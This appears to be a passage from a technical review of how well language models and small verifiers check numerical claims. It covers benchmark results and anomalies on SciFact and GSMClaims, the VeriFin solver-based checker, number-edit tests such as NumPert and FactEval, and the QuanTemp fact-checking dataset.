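The SciFact column of the table raises doubts about how Rao and colleagues ran their tests. It gives MiniCheck-7B a score of 50.0, but two other groups report much higher scores for MiniCheck on claims from the same dataset. In *GraphCheck*, one of these groups (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to have used a smaller MiniCheck model.

| Study | SciFact claims | Measure | MiniCheck's score |
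|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Development portion | Balanced accuracy | 50.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 809 from the training portion | Balanced accuracy | 78.1 |
| Seo and colleagues | 89 after filtering | Macro F1 | about 90 |

The choice of measure can't explain the gap. Seo and colleagues had 42 supported and 47 unsupported claims, and macro F1 and balanced accuracy are usually close when the split is this even.

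The choice of claims explains part of the difference in scores. Seo and colleagues had removed unclear claims, which made their sample fairly easy. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a weak general model, scored 86 on it. In *TriQua* (2026), two far larger models from the Qwen3.5 family scored 89 on the same 89 claims, no better than MiniCheck. With so few claims, the margin of error is about 6 points. Chen and colleagues used 809 claims that had not been filtered this way, which may be one reason for the lower score of 78.1. But using another portion of the same dataset seems unlikely to explain MiniCheck's score of 50.0.

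A verifier that returns the same verdict for every claim gets a balanced accuracy of exactly 50.0. MiniCheck would do this if, for example, the documents were missing from its input and it rejected everything. This kind of mistake is easy to make with SciFact. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, points out that when researchers use only the annotated evidence sentences as the document, every claim labelled "not enough information" has an empty document. That alone would have raised MiniCheck's score, since rejecting those claims is correct. The fault would have to affect the other claims too to produce a score of 50.0.

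The 21.7 for ThinknCheck without reasoning is even stranger. Guessing would have scored about 50, and reversing every one of this variant's verdicts would have given 78.3. The likeliest cause is that the scoring program could not read many of its answers and counted them as wrong. If the model guessed throughout and 57% of its answers were unreadable, its balanced accuracy would be:

(1 − 0.57) × 50 = 21.5

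The researchers generated answers with a setting that allows considerable randomness, which makes stray output more likely. They do not report how many answers were unreadable.

Differences in labelling are a less convincing explanation. SciFact originally had three labels, and a verifier with only two verdicts can score at most 66.7 when the score averages over all three. Under that scoring, ThinknCheck-Science's 66.4 would require near-perfect results on the two labels it can predict, which is hard to believe of such a small model. Rao and colleagues also state that they merged the labels into two.

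If something went wrong with MiniCheck on SciFact, the same could have happened on GSMClaims. Its 77.4 on LLM-AggreFact doesn't rule this out, because that figure matches the published leaderboard and may not come from a new run. The 51.3% is therefore provisional until someone repeats the test, though other evidence supports it, including MiniCheck's poor results on CoverBench.

ThinknCheck's 52.2% is more trustworthy. ThinknCheck tested its own model, and the same model and answer format scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, so the set-up clearly worked there. This result is enough to show that a verifier can do well on LLM-AggreFact while being almost unable to check school arithmetic.

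### Frontier models

All the verifiers in this comparison are small. Nobody appears to have published GSMClaims results for frontier models, the most capable general models, but they would very probably do well. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports that they solve more than 95% of GSM8K, the source of the claims. By the formula above, a model that solves 95% of the problems and guesses on the rest would judge 97.5% of the claims correctly. Some of the models' success on GSM8K may come from memorization, since the problems have been public since 2021.

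Results are similar on newer questions, which models are less likely to have memorised. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) asks 600 questions about company filings, with the totals hidden so that models have to calculate them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 597 correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than a quarter correctly. For sums of this kind, the gap has closed for the best general models but not for small ones, which developers often use as cheap verifiers.

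A model that can calculate correctly may still fail to notice a wrong calculation. Hall and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers, apparently the same model that had written them. On TAT-DQA, a set of questions about the tables and text in financial reports, the judge of GPT-5.5's answers approved 31 wrong ones. Those made up 7.7% of its approvals, so it must have approved about 400 of the 403 answers. This is a hard test, because GPT-5.5 had already got those 31 questions wrong once. Still, the result suggests that asking a strong model to check its own figures may achieve very little.

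Claims that combine calculation with other difficulties also remain harder than school maths. *SciTrue* (2026) tests models on pairs of scientific claims checked against tables and figures. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 score of 84.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.3, but they judged both claims correctly in only 69.9% and 74.4% of pairs, respectively. Pair accuracy would be a useful second measure for GSMClaims, where a verifier that gives both claims in a pair the same verdict would score 50% on claims and zero on pairs.

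Some databases are too large for any model to read through, so checking claims about them requires a program that searches the records and does the calculation. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about databases with up to millions of records, and more than half scored below 55%. Many also had trouble recognising when a database could not settle a claim, so arithmetic was not the only obstacle.

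### Handing the calculation to a program

Programs also help with much smaller amounts of data. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested language models on adding pairs of long numbers. With 20 digits, most of them made a noticeable number of mistakes, mainly from carrying errors and misaligned digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually calculated the sum with a short script. These models are now more than a year old, and few real claims involve 20-digit numbers. But a program can add numbers of any length correctly, so a verifier that uses one doesn't need to be good at arithmetic.

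Hall and colleagues' system, VeriFin, applies this idea to company accounts. It relies on XBRL, a format in which companies attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their filings. Suppose a model has answered a question about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. VeriFin checks the answer in three steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and which formula the check needs.
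2. VeriFin looks up the figures by their labels. It accepts the formula only if it comes from the question, the filing or a list of standard financial definitions.
3. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true at once, compares the result with the answer.

In millions of dollars, Apple spent 34,550 on research and development and 27,601 on selling and administration. Z3 therefore receives these conditions:

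x₁ = 34,550

x₂ = 27,601

total = x₁ + x₂

|total − answer| ≤ 0.5

An answer of 62,151 meets all four conditions, so VeriFin accepts it. An answer of 62,511, with two digits swapped, fails the last one, so VeriFin rejects it. The 0.5 is half the smallest unit in the filing and gives a fixed rule for rounding, on which human annotators often disagree. If VeriFin can't find a figure or a reliable formula, it gives no verdict.

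Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six language models' answers to the team's own 600 questions, the 403 from TAT-DQA and 67 from FinanceBench. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Answers from | Questions | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Wrong answers VeriFin accepted | Correct answers VeriFin accepted | Correct answers VeriFin rejected | No verdict from VeriFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
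| Qwen3-30B | Own set | 87 | 0 | 304 | 63 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B | TAT-DQA | 44 | 0 | 196 | 73 | 82 |
| Qwen3-30B | FinanceBench | 23 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Own set | 1 | 0 | 560 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA | 31 | 0 | 282 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench | 9 | 0 | 34 | 6 | 20 |

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set, so its precision was 100%. For Qwen3-30B on the researchers' own questions, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. The judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, and only 51.8% of its verdicts were right.

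But VeriFin rejects many correct answers. Over all 18 combinations, it accepted 3,025 correct answers, rejected 710, and gave no verdict on others. With a very strong model, the check can do more harm than good. GPT-5.5 gave only 3 wrong answers to the 600 questions, and to catch them VeriFin also rejected 37 correct ones. That may be acceptable to an auditor but not to someone who wants a quick estimate.

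The amount of evidence behind the 100% also varies widely. For GPT-5.5 on the researchers' own questions, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 99.3%. On FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten answers from each of two small models, so the lower bound for those models is 69.2%.

The tests suited VeriFin in other ways too. Hall and colleagues built their 600 questions from the same calculation rules in the filings that VeriFin uses to check answers. They added 19 definitions written for FinanceBench's questions, and kept only the TAT-DQA questions that had matching machine-readable filings. VeriFin may well do worse on accounts that its designers did not prepare for, although ideally it would give no verdict on them.

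Many of the wrong rejections did not come from arithmetic errors. In two cases, Z3 calculated correctly but from the wrong inputs. In one, VeriFin checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. In the other, it mistook the value of a company's property after depreciation for the value before depreciation, then applied an unnecessary adjustment.

The same limit would apply to a small verifier with a calculator, which Rao and colleagues suggest as a next step. If a calculator removed every error they classed as arithmetic, ThinknCheck's accuracy on GSMClaims would rise from 52.2% to about 73%. To score higher, the model would also have to pick out the right numbers from the document and stop rejecting totals that the document does not state.

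## Experiments that change only the numbers

The claims in GSMClaims differ from ordinary claims in subject and style as well as in the arithmetic they require, so a verifier's errors on them could have several causes. Changing one number in an ordinary claim narrows the possible causes. The researcher takes a claim that the document supports and replaces the number with a wrong one, which reverses the correct verdict, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the verifier gives the same verdict as before, it either missed the new number or treated the difference as unimportant.

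*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) gives an example of a label-flipping edit, based on a market analysis that puts a company's 2020 revenue at 5,000,000 dollars. A model correctly accepted a claim with that figure, but it also accepted an edited claim that the revenue was fifty million dollars.

A verifier that rejects everything would get full marks on a test made up only of edits that make true claims false. The test therefore also needs edits that change how a number is written but leave the claim true, such as spelling it out as "five million dollars". A verifier that compares the quantities will accept that edit and reject one that changes the amount to fifty million.

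Because these experiments use planted errors, they can show whether a verifier detects a wrong number, but not how often wrong numbers occur in practice.

### Six ways to edit a number

Aarnes and Setty took 260 true and 604 false claims from QuanTemp, a collection of fact-checked numerical claims. They removed the fact-checkers' summaries from the evidence so the models could not copy the verdict. A program then edited the numbers in six ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

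| Edit | Original | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | – | 423,823 |
| Masking | 100,000 | – | ###### |
| Minus sign | 4% | – | -4% |

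None of these edits adds a calculation. The verifier has to read a number written in words, or decide whether one number is close to another or falls within a range. The test is therefore more basic than GSMClaims, and a verifier that can do school arithmetic should do well on it.

The main comparison covered three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Qwen3-32B) and five commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Aarnes and Setty ran some of them both with and without a reasoning step. They used three kinds of prompt:

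- instructions only
- instructions with one true and one false claim as worked examples
- instructions with six edited claims, one of each kind, all labelled false

### GPT-5's results

With instructions only, GPT-5 judged 198 of the 260 unedited true claims and 575 of the 604 unedited false claims correctly:

pooled accuracy = (198 + 575) / 864 = 89.5%

Its results on true claims that an edit had made false varied enormously.

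| Claims | Number of claims | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| True, unedited | 260 | 76.2% |
| False, unedited | 604 | 95.2% |
| Wrong approximation | 170 | 93.5% |
| Wrong range | 188 | 92.0% |
| Random replacement | 213 | 89.2% |
| Wrong number in words | 213 | 86.4% |
| Minus sign | 51 | 33.3% |
| Masked number | 213 | 19.7% |

The two lowest scores are even weaker than they look. GPT-5 rejected 23.8% of the original, true claims. If it detected none of the edits, it would still reject about that share of the edited claims, and those rejections would now count as correct. It would therefore score about 23.8% without detecting any edits, and its actual score on masked numbers was lower than that.

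On minus signs, GPT-5 judged 17 of 51 claims correctly (95% interval: 22% to 47%), so the minus sign may have had no effect on its judgments. With random replacement, its rejection rate rose by 65 percentage points after the edit, so it clearly detected most of the new numbers.

The problem with minus signs would hardly lower an overall score. If a test suite contained the 864 unedited claims and all 51 minus-sign claims, GPT-5 would still score 86.3%.

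Aarnes and Setty mostly report the results as drops from a model's accuracy on unedited true claims. This can mislead, because a model that accepts more true claims has further to fall. If a model accepts a share a of true claims and never notices an edit, its accuracy goes from a to 1 − a:

drop = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

For GPT-5, this gives a drop of 52 points, compared with an actual drop of 56 on masked numbers. For GPT-4o-mini, which accepted 85.4% of unedited true claims, it gives 71 points, compared with an actual drop of 74. GPT-4o-mini's drop was larger mostly because it did better on the unedited claims.

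The abstract says that even leading commercial systems drop by "up to 62%", but the tables show larger drops. GPT-4o-mini fell by 74 points, and GPT-4o fell by 73 points on masked numbers when the prompt included two worked examples. Llama 3.3 fell by 83 points, the most of any model in the main comparison. The 62% figure may refer to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell by 62.1 points on masked numbers with the two-example prompt. These drops are also in percentage points, not percent. Gemini's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 22.9%, a relative decline of 73%.

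### Whether the edited claims are really false

The worst results come from the edits whose labels are easiest to dispute. For example, a claim that Wembley Stadium seats "######" people gives no number, so "unverifiable" would be a better label than "false", but the models could answer only true or false.

*NumPert* adds to the doubt by describing masking as an edit that requires the model to infer the number from the evidence. Models often did this. One claim was that state offices had spent more than a masked sum on vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash found a figure of more than $11 million in the evidence, treated the mask as a placeholder for it, and accepted the claim. This counted as an error, although a person with the same instructions might well have done the same. The low scores on masked numbers are therefore weak evidence of whether models can compare quantities.

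The minus sign is a fairer test, since inflation of -2.9% is different from inflation of 2.9%. But the sign can look like a stray hyphen, and in their written reasoning the models often dismissed it as a typing error. Few claims test this edit because it applies only to percentages.

Some of the wrong numbers in words are debatable too, because the program raised the original number by only 10%. One edited claim was that some states were getting more than $330,000 in federal aid per reported COVID-19 case, while New York was getting about $13,200. New York's figure in the evidence was $12,000. Gemini called the discrepancies minor and accepted the claim, which would be a mistake in an audit but perhaps not in a conversation.

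Small changes are also harder to detect. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, repeated the experiment with other models and grouped the edited claims by the size of the change. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, judged 88% of claims correctly when the number had changed by no more than 10%, and 97% when it had changed by more than 100%. Most of these claims were false even before the edit, which raises both scores and probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

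Random replacement and wrong ranges avoid most of these objections. A claim of 423,823 is plainly false if the figure in the evidence is 100,000. The best models did well at rejecting the false versions these edits produced.

### The lean towards "false"

A model must accept correct claims as well as reject false ones. GPT-4o rejected 91.5% of wrong ranges but accepted only 55.3% of correct ones, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for a figure of 25 percent. Its rejection rate alone may therefore overstate how well it understands intervals. The table shows both rates for six models with the instructions-only prompt. The last column is the mean of the two rates, which equals balanced accuracy on the edited ranges.

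| Model | Wrong ranges rejected | Correct ranges accepted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91.0% | 77.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.0% | 73.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 79.8% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5% | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 55.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 93.1% | 43.9% | 68.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning rejected wrong ranges more often than any other model, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones and had the lowest mean. GPT-4o-mini looks much weaker than GPT-4o in the first column of results, but its mean is higher.

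GPT-4o has some skill with ranges. Its two scores add up to 147%, whereas they would add up to about 100% if it rejected ranges regardless of the numbers. But it also tends to answer "false", so its 91.5% score overstates that skill.

The lean toward answering "false" is strongest when a claim is less precise than the evidence. GPT-4o accepted 80.0% of true claims in their original form and 80.3% when the number was written in words, but only 68.8% of correct approximations and 55.3% of correct ranges. A general tendency to answer "false" would have lowered all four figures, so GPT-4o seems to reject approximations and ranges because they are less precise.

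Other models have shown the same strictness. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) used two language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, to check program-generated claims against the statistics they were generated from. Llama 3.3 called a claim false if it involved any rounding, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow small differences. Most of Qwen3's "false" verdicts also came from minor rounding.

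The edits themselves may cause some of the rejections. The 2026 study by Aarnes and Setty gives "over 25–35 million filed" as a correct version of "over 30 million filed". The phrase is awkward, and it is unclear what "over" a range means, so a verifier might reject it for that reason alone.

Apart from any effect of precision, the models also leaned toward judging claims false. Every model in the main comparison judged unedited false claims more accurately than unedited true ones. Fact-checkers mostly write about dubious claims, so a model trained on many fact-checks may be biased toward judging such claims false. Devasier and colleagues also asked a smaller Qwen3 model to judge claims from memory, without any statistics. It answered "false" 89% of the time, although slightly more than half of the claims were true.

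A model's bias toward reporting errors can be extreme. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) took real financial statements from 43 large companies and changed one figure in some of them by 0.5% to 20%. In nine of 14 complete test runs with different language models, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the error-free statements as wrong. These models would have looked excellent if judged only by how many planted errors they caught. The prompt gave them a list of relationships to check, which may have encouraged them to report errors.

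One model in Panda's study caught every planted error and raised no false alarms. When Panda rounded the figures, as in real statements, the model caught only 79% of the errors. The unrounded decimals had probably made some of the edits easier to spot. An edited number should therefore look like the original in every respect except its value.

Models can also correctly ignore harmless edits but miss ones that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven language models on edits to a text's wording and scope, such as removing a condition or a hedge. The models kept their verdict on 94.5% of edits that should not have mattered, but responded to only 31.9% of those that should have. A test with only harmless edits would have made these models look very reliable.

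### Numbers in words in FactEval

The benchmark FactEval (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) contains only edits to claims that should leave the verdict unchanged. One of its 16 edits rewrites digits as words, for example "number 23" as "number twenty-three". The claims come from FEVER, an older collection about Wikipedia articles, and are labeled supported, refuted or not enough information.

| Model | Unedited | Numbers in words | Contractions |
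|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on FEVER | 94.0% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.4% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 47.2% | 47.6% |

Accuracy fell for all four models, by as much as 12 points for BERT. But it fell by almost the same amount when the edit changed "did not" to "didn't". BERT also lost between 12 and 13 points on several other mild edits, such as replacing adjectives with synonyms. A cause common to all these edits seems more likely than trouble with numbers. For instance, the editing program may have changed the spacing or capital letters in every claim.

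The results in *NumPert* suggest that larger models have no serious difficulty reading numbers written in words. GPT-5 accepted 77.0% of true claims with the number in words, against 76.2% of unedited ones, and Llama 3.3 accepted 86.4%, against 87.3%.

FactEval has no edit that changes a number's value, so it cannot show whether a verifier would notice a wrong one. It does compare unedited claims that mention a date or time with claims that don't. Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that all the models do worse when a claim includes such information. Their figures mostly support this, with scores up to 11 points lower, but Gemma did about 2 points better on these claims under two of the three prompts. The two groups may also differ in difficulty for other reasons, a problem that editing a single detail avoids.

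### Edited claims in the prompt

The third prompt in *NumPert* warned models that the numbers in the evidence may not match the claim, then gave six examples. One paired the claim that Saturn has 789 moons with evidence that it has 274. Aarnes and Setty tried this prompt on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without a reasoning step. The table compares this prompt with the instructions-only prompt.

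| Model | Minus signs caught | Masked numbers caught | Wrong ranges rejected | Correct ranges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% → 76% | 16% → 68% | 80% → 89% | 62% → 44% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 34% → 74% | 12% → 45% | 88% → 95% | 78% → 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 75% | 26% → 29% | 93% → 95% | 44% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 59% → 88% | 17% → 26% | 90% → 91% | 62% → 55% |

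All four models got much better at detecting minus signs. Each of the six examples showed the model one kind of edit and labelled it false, so part of the gain on minus signs and masked numbers comes from telling the model the expected answer. Even with the examples, Gemini accepted most claims with masked numbers.

The examples also made most of the models reject more true claims. With reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on unedited true claims fell from 71.5% to 63.1%. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, it fell from 86.0% to either 71.2% or 77.6% (two tables in the paper imply different figures). Only Gemini without reasoning largely avoided this problem, losing less than a point on unedited true claims and accepting more of the correct ranges.

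The examples made Qwen3-32B without reasoning more likely to reject ranges, both correct and wrong, but no better at telling them apart. It rejected 9 percentage points more of the wrong ranges but accepted 18 points fewer of the correct ones, so the mean of the two rates fell from 71% to 67%.

The prompt with one true and one false example could instead make models more likely to accept ranges, whether correct or wrong. With this prompt, Llama 3.3 accepted 86% of correct ranges, up from 70%, but rejected only 58% of wrong ones, down from 82%. A few lines of text can therefore change how readily a model accepts ranges by more than the usual gap between competing models.

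The models' written reasoning shows how the six examples could help. One edited claim said that about 34,000 veterans had lost health insurance, while the highest estimate in the evidence was 23,000. With instructions only, Qwen3-32B identified the difference but repeated itself for nearly 7,000 tokens, mentioning the figure from the evidence 198 times, and reached the wrong verdict. With the examples in the prompt, it rejected the claim after about 200 tokens.

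### A newer model and retrained models

The 2026 study applied the same six edits to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. With instructions only, the model did little better than GPT-5. It accepted 78.1% of unedited true claims. It rejected 90.1% of claims with a randomly replaced number, but only 39.2% of those with a minus sign and 17.0% of those with a masked number. It did better with ranges, accepting 82.4% of the correct ones and rejecting 93.4% of the wrong ones. The two studies used slightly different sets of claims, so small differences between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro mean little. Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra.

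Aarnes and Setty also retrained Qwen3-8B on several mixtures of claims. The table shows what each mixture did to its accuracy.

| Training claims | Unedited true | Unedited false | True claims that an edit made false | True claims that an edit left true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.4% | 94.3% | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| Unedited only | 95.8% | 96.8% | 8.7% | 95.8% |
| Unedited and random replacement | 94.7% | 95.0% | 80.6% | 58.9% |
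| Unedited and all six edits | 93.2% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 91.4% |

Training on unedited claims alone gives the clearest example in either study of a good overall score hiding a failure. The retrained model's accuracy on all unedited claims rose from about 92% to 96.5%, but it accepted more than 90% of true claims after an edit had made them false. It had apparently learned to recognise true claims by features other than their numbers.

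The model that was also trained on random replacements had the opposite problem, rejecting 93.7% of wrong ranges but accepting only 18.4% of correct ones.

Training on all six edits worked well in both directions. The perfect score on masked numbers is not impressive, though, because every masked claim in the training data was false, so the model could answer from the mask alone. When masks were left out of the training data, the model caught only 13% of them. It still caught 67% of the minus-sign edits when those were left out, so part of what it learned carried over to an edit it had not seen.

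A test on Spanish claims shows how pooling can hide such a gain. When an edit changed a number's value, the retrained model was 99.6% accurate and the original model 97.2%. But nine in ten of those claims had been false before the edit, and both models judged nearly all of them correctly. Among true claims that any of the edits had made false, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 97.1%. The 73.7% is uncertain because the original model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of these 717 claims.

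The retrained model had also learned a narrower rule than its scores suggest. Aarnes and Setty tested it on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after a revision. They kept 5,227 pairs in which the claim stays the same but a number changes in the evidence, so that one version supports the claim and the other contradicts it. The original model judged both versions correctly in 84.3% of pairs, and the retrained model in only 54.5%.

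Its typical mistake was to accept a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the edited claims in its training data but not for a claim that sets a minimum. The original model also had the advantage of writing out its reasoning, while the retrained one gave only a verdict. After training on both kinds of data, the model judged 97.2% of the VitaminC pairs correctly and kept its accuracy on the edited claims.

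## Claims collected from fact-checkers

Planted errors show whether a verifier notices a wrong number, but public claims can also mislead by using a convenient starting year or applying a figure to the wrong group. Fact-checkers publish verdicts on such claims every day, and several research groups have turned those verdicts into tests.

Unlike LLM-AggreFact, most of these tests require the system to find the evidence itself and include a third label for claims that are only partly right. Both differences can lower a score for reasons unrelated to numbers.

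### QuanTemp

In 2024, Venktesh and colleagues built QuanTemp from claims checked by 45 fact-checking organisations, keeping only English claims that contain numbers or dates. Of the 15,514 claims, 58% are false, 19% are true and 23% are "conflicting", which means partly right. The researchers collected 423,320 snippets of evidence through web searches, leaving out fact-checking sites so that systems could not copy the verdict.

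An automatic classifier sorted the claims into four types.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 47% | Unemployment in Ohio is 7.2%, but over 10% with people who have stopped looking for work |
| Temporal | 27% | The 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of Aerosmith's song "Walk This Way" |
| Interval | 15% | The average homeowner in Austin pays about $1,300 to $1,400 towards school districts elsewhere |
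| Comparison | 11% | A vaccine safety body has recorded 20 times more adverse reactions to COVID vaccines than the government regulator |

The types describe what a claim contains, not the reasoning needed to check it. The Aerosmith claim counts as temporal because it mentions a year, but checking it means finding out where the band got its title. Two annotators reviewed 250 of the classifier's decisions and accepted 199, so about one claim in five may be in the wrong group.

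Some claims contain figures but need no calculation to check. One says that under a Republican plan, American families earning $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. Both figures match the evidence, but the increase would affect only 8 million households with incomes up to about that level. The claim is false because it applies the increase to all such families.

### Results by type and verdict

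The systems that Venktesh and colleagues tested search for evidence, pick three snippets and pass them to a model that gives the verdict. The best model was a version of RoBERTa-large, an older language model with 355 million parameters, that had already trained on numerical questions. Its macro F1 was 58.3, the mean of three very different scores:

macro F1 = (77.9 for false + 49.7 for true + 47.3 for conflicting) / 3 = 58.3

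The next table gives macro F1 by claim type for this model and two others. The second column shows how many test claims of each type are false.

| Type | Share false | Best model | RoBERTa-large | T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 51% | 57.0 | 53.6 | 43.5 |
| Temporal | 74% | 60.3 | 59.3 | 32.1 |
| Interval | 63% | 56.5 | 51.6 | 43.6 |
| Comparison | 33% | 52.5 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| All claims | 57% | 58.3 | 54.4 | 45.0 |

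The best model did worst on comparison claims. Doing as well on them as on temporal claims would have raised its comparison score by 7.8 points but its overall score by only about 0.8.

The discrepancy is larger for the other two models. RoBERTa-large beat T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters, by more than 9 points overall but scored 4.5 points lower on comparisons. The test set probably contains about 265 comparison claims, so the 4.5-point deficit could be noise, but RoBERTa-large's overall lead clearly did not carry over to comparisons.

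The mix of verdicts explains some of the differences between types. The shares in the second column follow from the score that Venktesh and colleagues report for answering "false" every time. If a proportion p of the claims are false, that strategy has a recall of 1 and a precision of p on the false claims, and it scores zero on the other two labels:

macro F1 = ⅓ × 2p / (1 + p)

Always answering "false" gives a macro F1 of 16.5 on comparison claims and 28.4 on temporal claims, which means that 33% of the comparison claims and 74% of the temporal claims are labelled false. A model that leans towards "false" will be right more often on temporal claims, regardless of how well it reasons about dates. On weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency, the best model scored 75.6 on temporal claims and 52.3 on comparisons. This 23.3-point gap is three times as large as the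 gap in macro F1.

### Missing evidence and poor reasoning

A system can also give a wrong verdict because its search never found the figures it needed. The way to separate this from poor reasoning is to give the same kind of model better evidence and see how much its score improves. Venktesh and colleagues did this with a version of RoBERTa-large, using three sources of evidence:

- snippets from a search for the claim itself
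- snippets from searches for several yes-or-no questions about the claim, which GPT-3.5 wrote
- the fact-checkers' own explanations of their verdicts

| Type | Search for the claim | Search for questions | Fact-checkers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 49.6 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Temporal | 60.3 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Interval | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Comparison | 40.7 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| All claims | 52.5 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

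Better evidence raised the score on comparison claims by 20 points, about twice the overall gain. With the fact-checkers' explanations, comparisons were no longer the hardest type of claim, so much of their apparent difficulty had come from the search. This is likely because a comparison needs at least two figures, and a search for the whole claim may find only one.

The training data also affected the scores. When the researchers added claims without numbers to it and kept the fact-checkers' explanations as evidence, the comparison score fell from 60.7 to 52.0, while the overall score fell by only about 4 points.

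Some of QuanTemp's snippets date from after the claim, when journalists may already have corrected it, so a system can find evidence that a fact-checker would not have had at the time. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduces QuanTemp++, which pairs the same claims with newly collected evidence, all from pages older than the claim.

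They also measured how much an excellent search would help. GPT-3.5 read each fact-checker's explanation and wrote the search queries that the fact-checker might have used. No real system could do this, because the explanation doesn't exist until someone has checked the claim. With these queries, the top ten results contained 54% of the relevant snippets, up from 32%. The table shows the effect on the verdicts.

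| Evidence | True | False | Conflicting | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 79.9 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 63.2% |
| Search for the claim | 53.4 | 81.5 | 31.0 | 55.3 | 66.5% |
| Search with the fact-checker's likely queries | 45.7 | 80.8 | 50.3 | 58.9 | 66.5% |
| Fact-checkers' explanations | 56.9 | 82.9 | 48.8 | 62.9 | 69.7% |

A much better search raised macro F1 by only 3.6 points and left accuracy unchanged. V and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble understanding ranges, thresholds and other numerical information even when they were given it. That may be true, but the model also seems to have moved many of its verdicts from "true" to "conflicting", which can raise macro F1 without raising accuracy. With the better search, its score rose by 19 points on conflicting claims and fell by almost 8 on true claims.

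The model in the first row saw no evidence but still scored 50.7, so it must have used the wording or subject of the claims. On conflicting claims, it did almost as well as the model that read the fact-checkers' explanations. A model can therefore get most of a score in the high fifties on QuanTemp without checking any numbers.

The 62.9 in the last row also depends on more than reasoning. A fact-checker's explanation often contains the calculation and the conclusion, so a model that still gets the verdict wrong may have misread the text. Some errors may also come from the way the researchers merged the labels of 45 organisations into three. Newer models can score higher. In the experiment with edited claims, GPT-5 judged 89.5% of the unedited QuanTemp claims correctly, although that test left out the conflicting ones.

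### What a comparative word means

Some disagreements about comparisons would remain even with perfect evidence and arithmetic. If the regulator in QuanTemp's example had recorded 1,000 adverse reactions, "20 times more" could mean 20,000 or 21,000.

*A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes a clearer case. Its system checks a claim about a table using three language-model agents, one to plan the check, one to carry it out and one to review the result. One claim, from a scientific paper, was that models using a method called BoC "outperform" models using two other methods. BoC beat one of these methods on every measure, but tied with the other on some measures and beat it on the rest. The correct label was "supported", but when the reviewer was a small model called GPT-20B, it rejected the claim because of the ties.

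"Outperform" has at least three reasonable readings. Suppose method X scores 84, 90 and 77 on three tests, and method Y scores 84, 86 and 75.

| Reading | Condition | Does X outperform Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | X scores higher on every test | No, they tie on the first |
| No losses | X never scores lower and scores higher at least once | Yes |
| Average | X has the higher mean | Yes, 83.7 against 81.7 |

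If Y had scored 85 on the first test, the claim would be true only under the third reading. A verifier that reads the claim differently from the annotators can therefore disagree with them even if it gets every subtraction right.

The instructions may have caused this disagreement. Saha and colleagues told the second agent that "outperform" does not require a higher score on every measure. The reviewer's instructions omit this rule and define a supported claim as one that the evidence backs "in full", so GPT-20B's strict reading fits them quite well.

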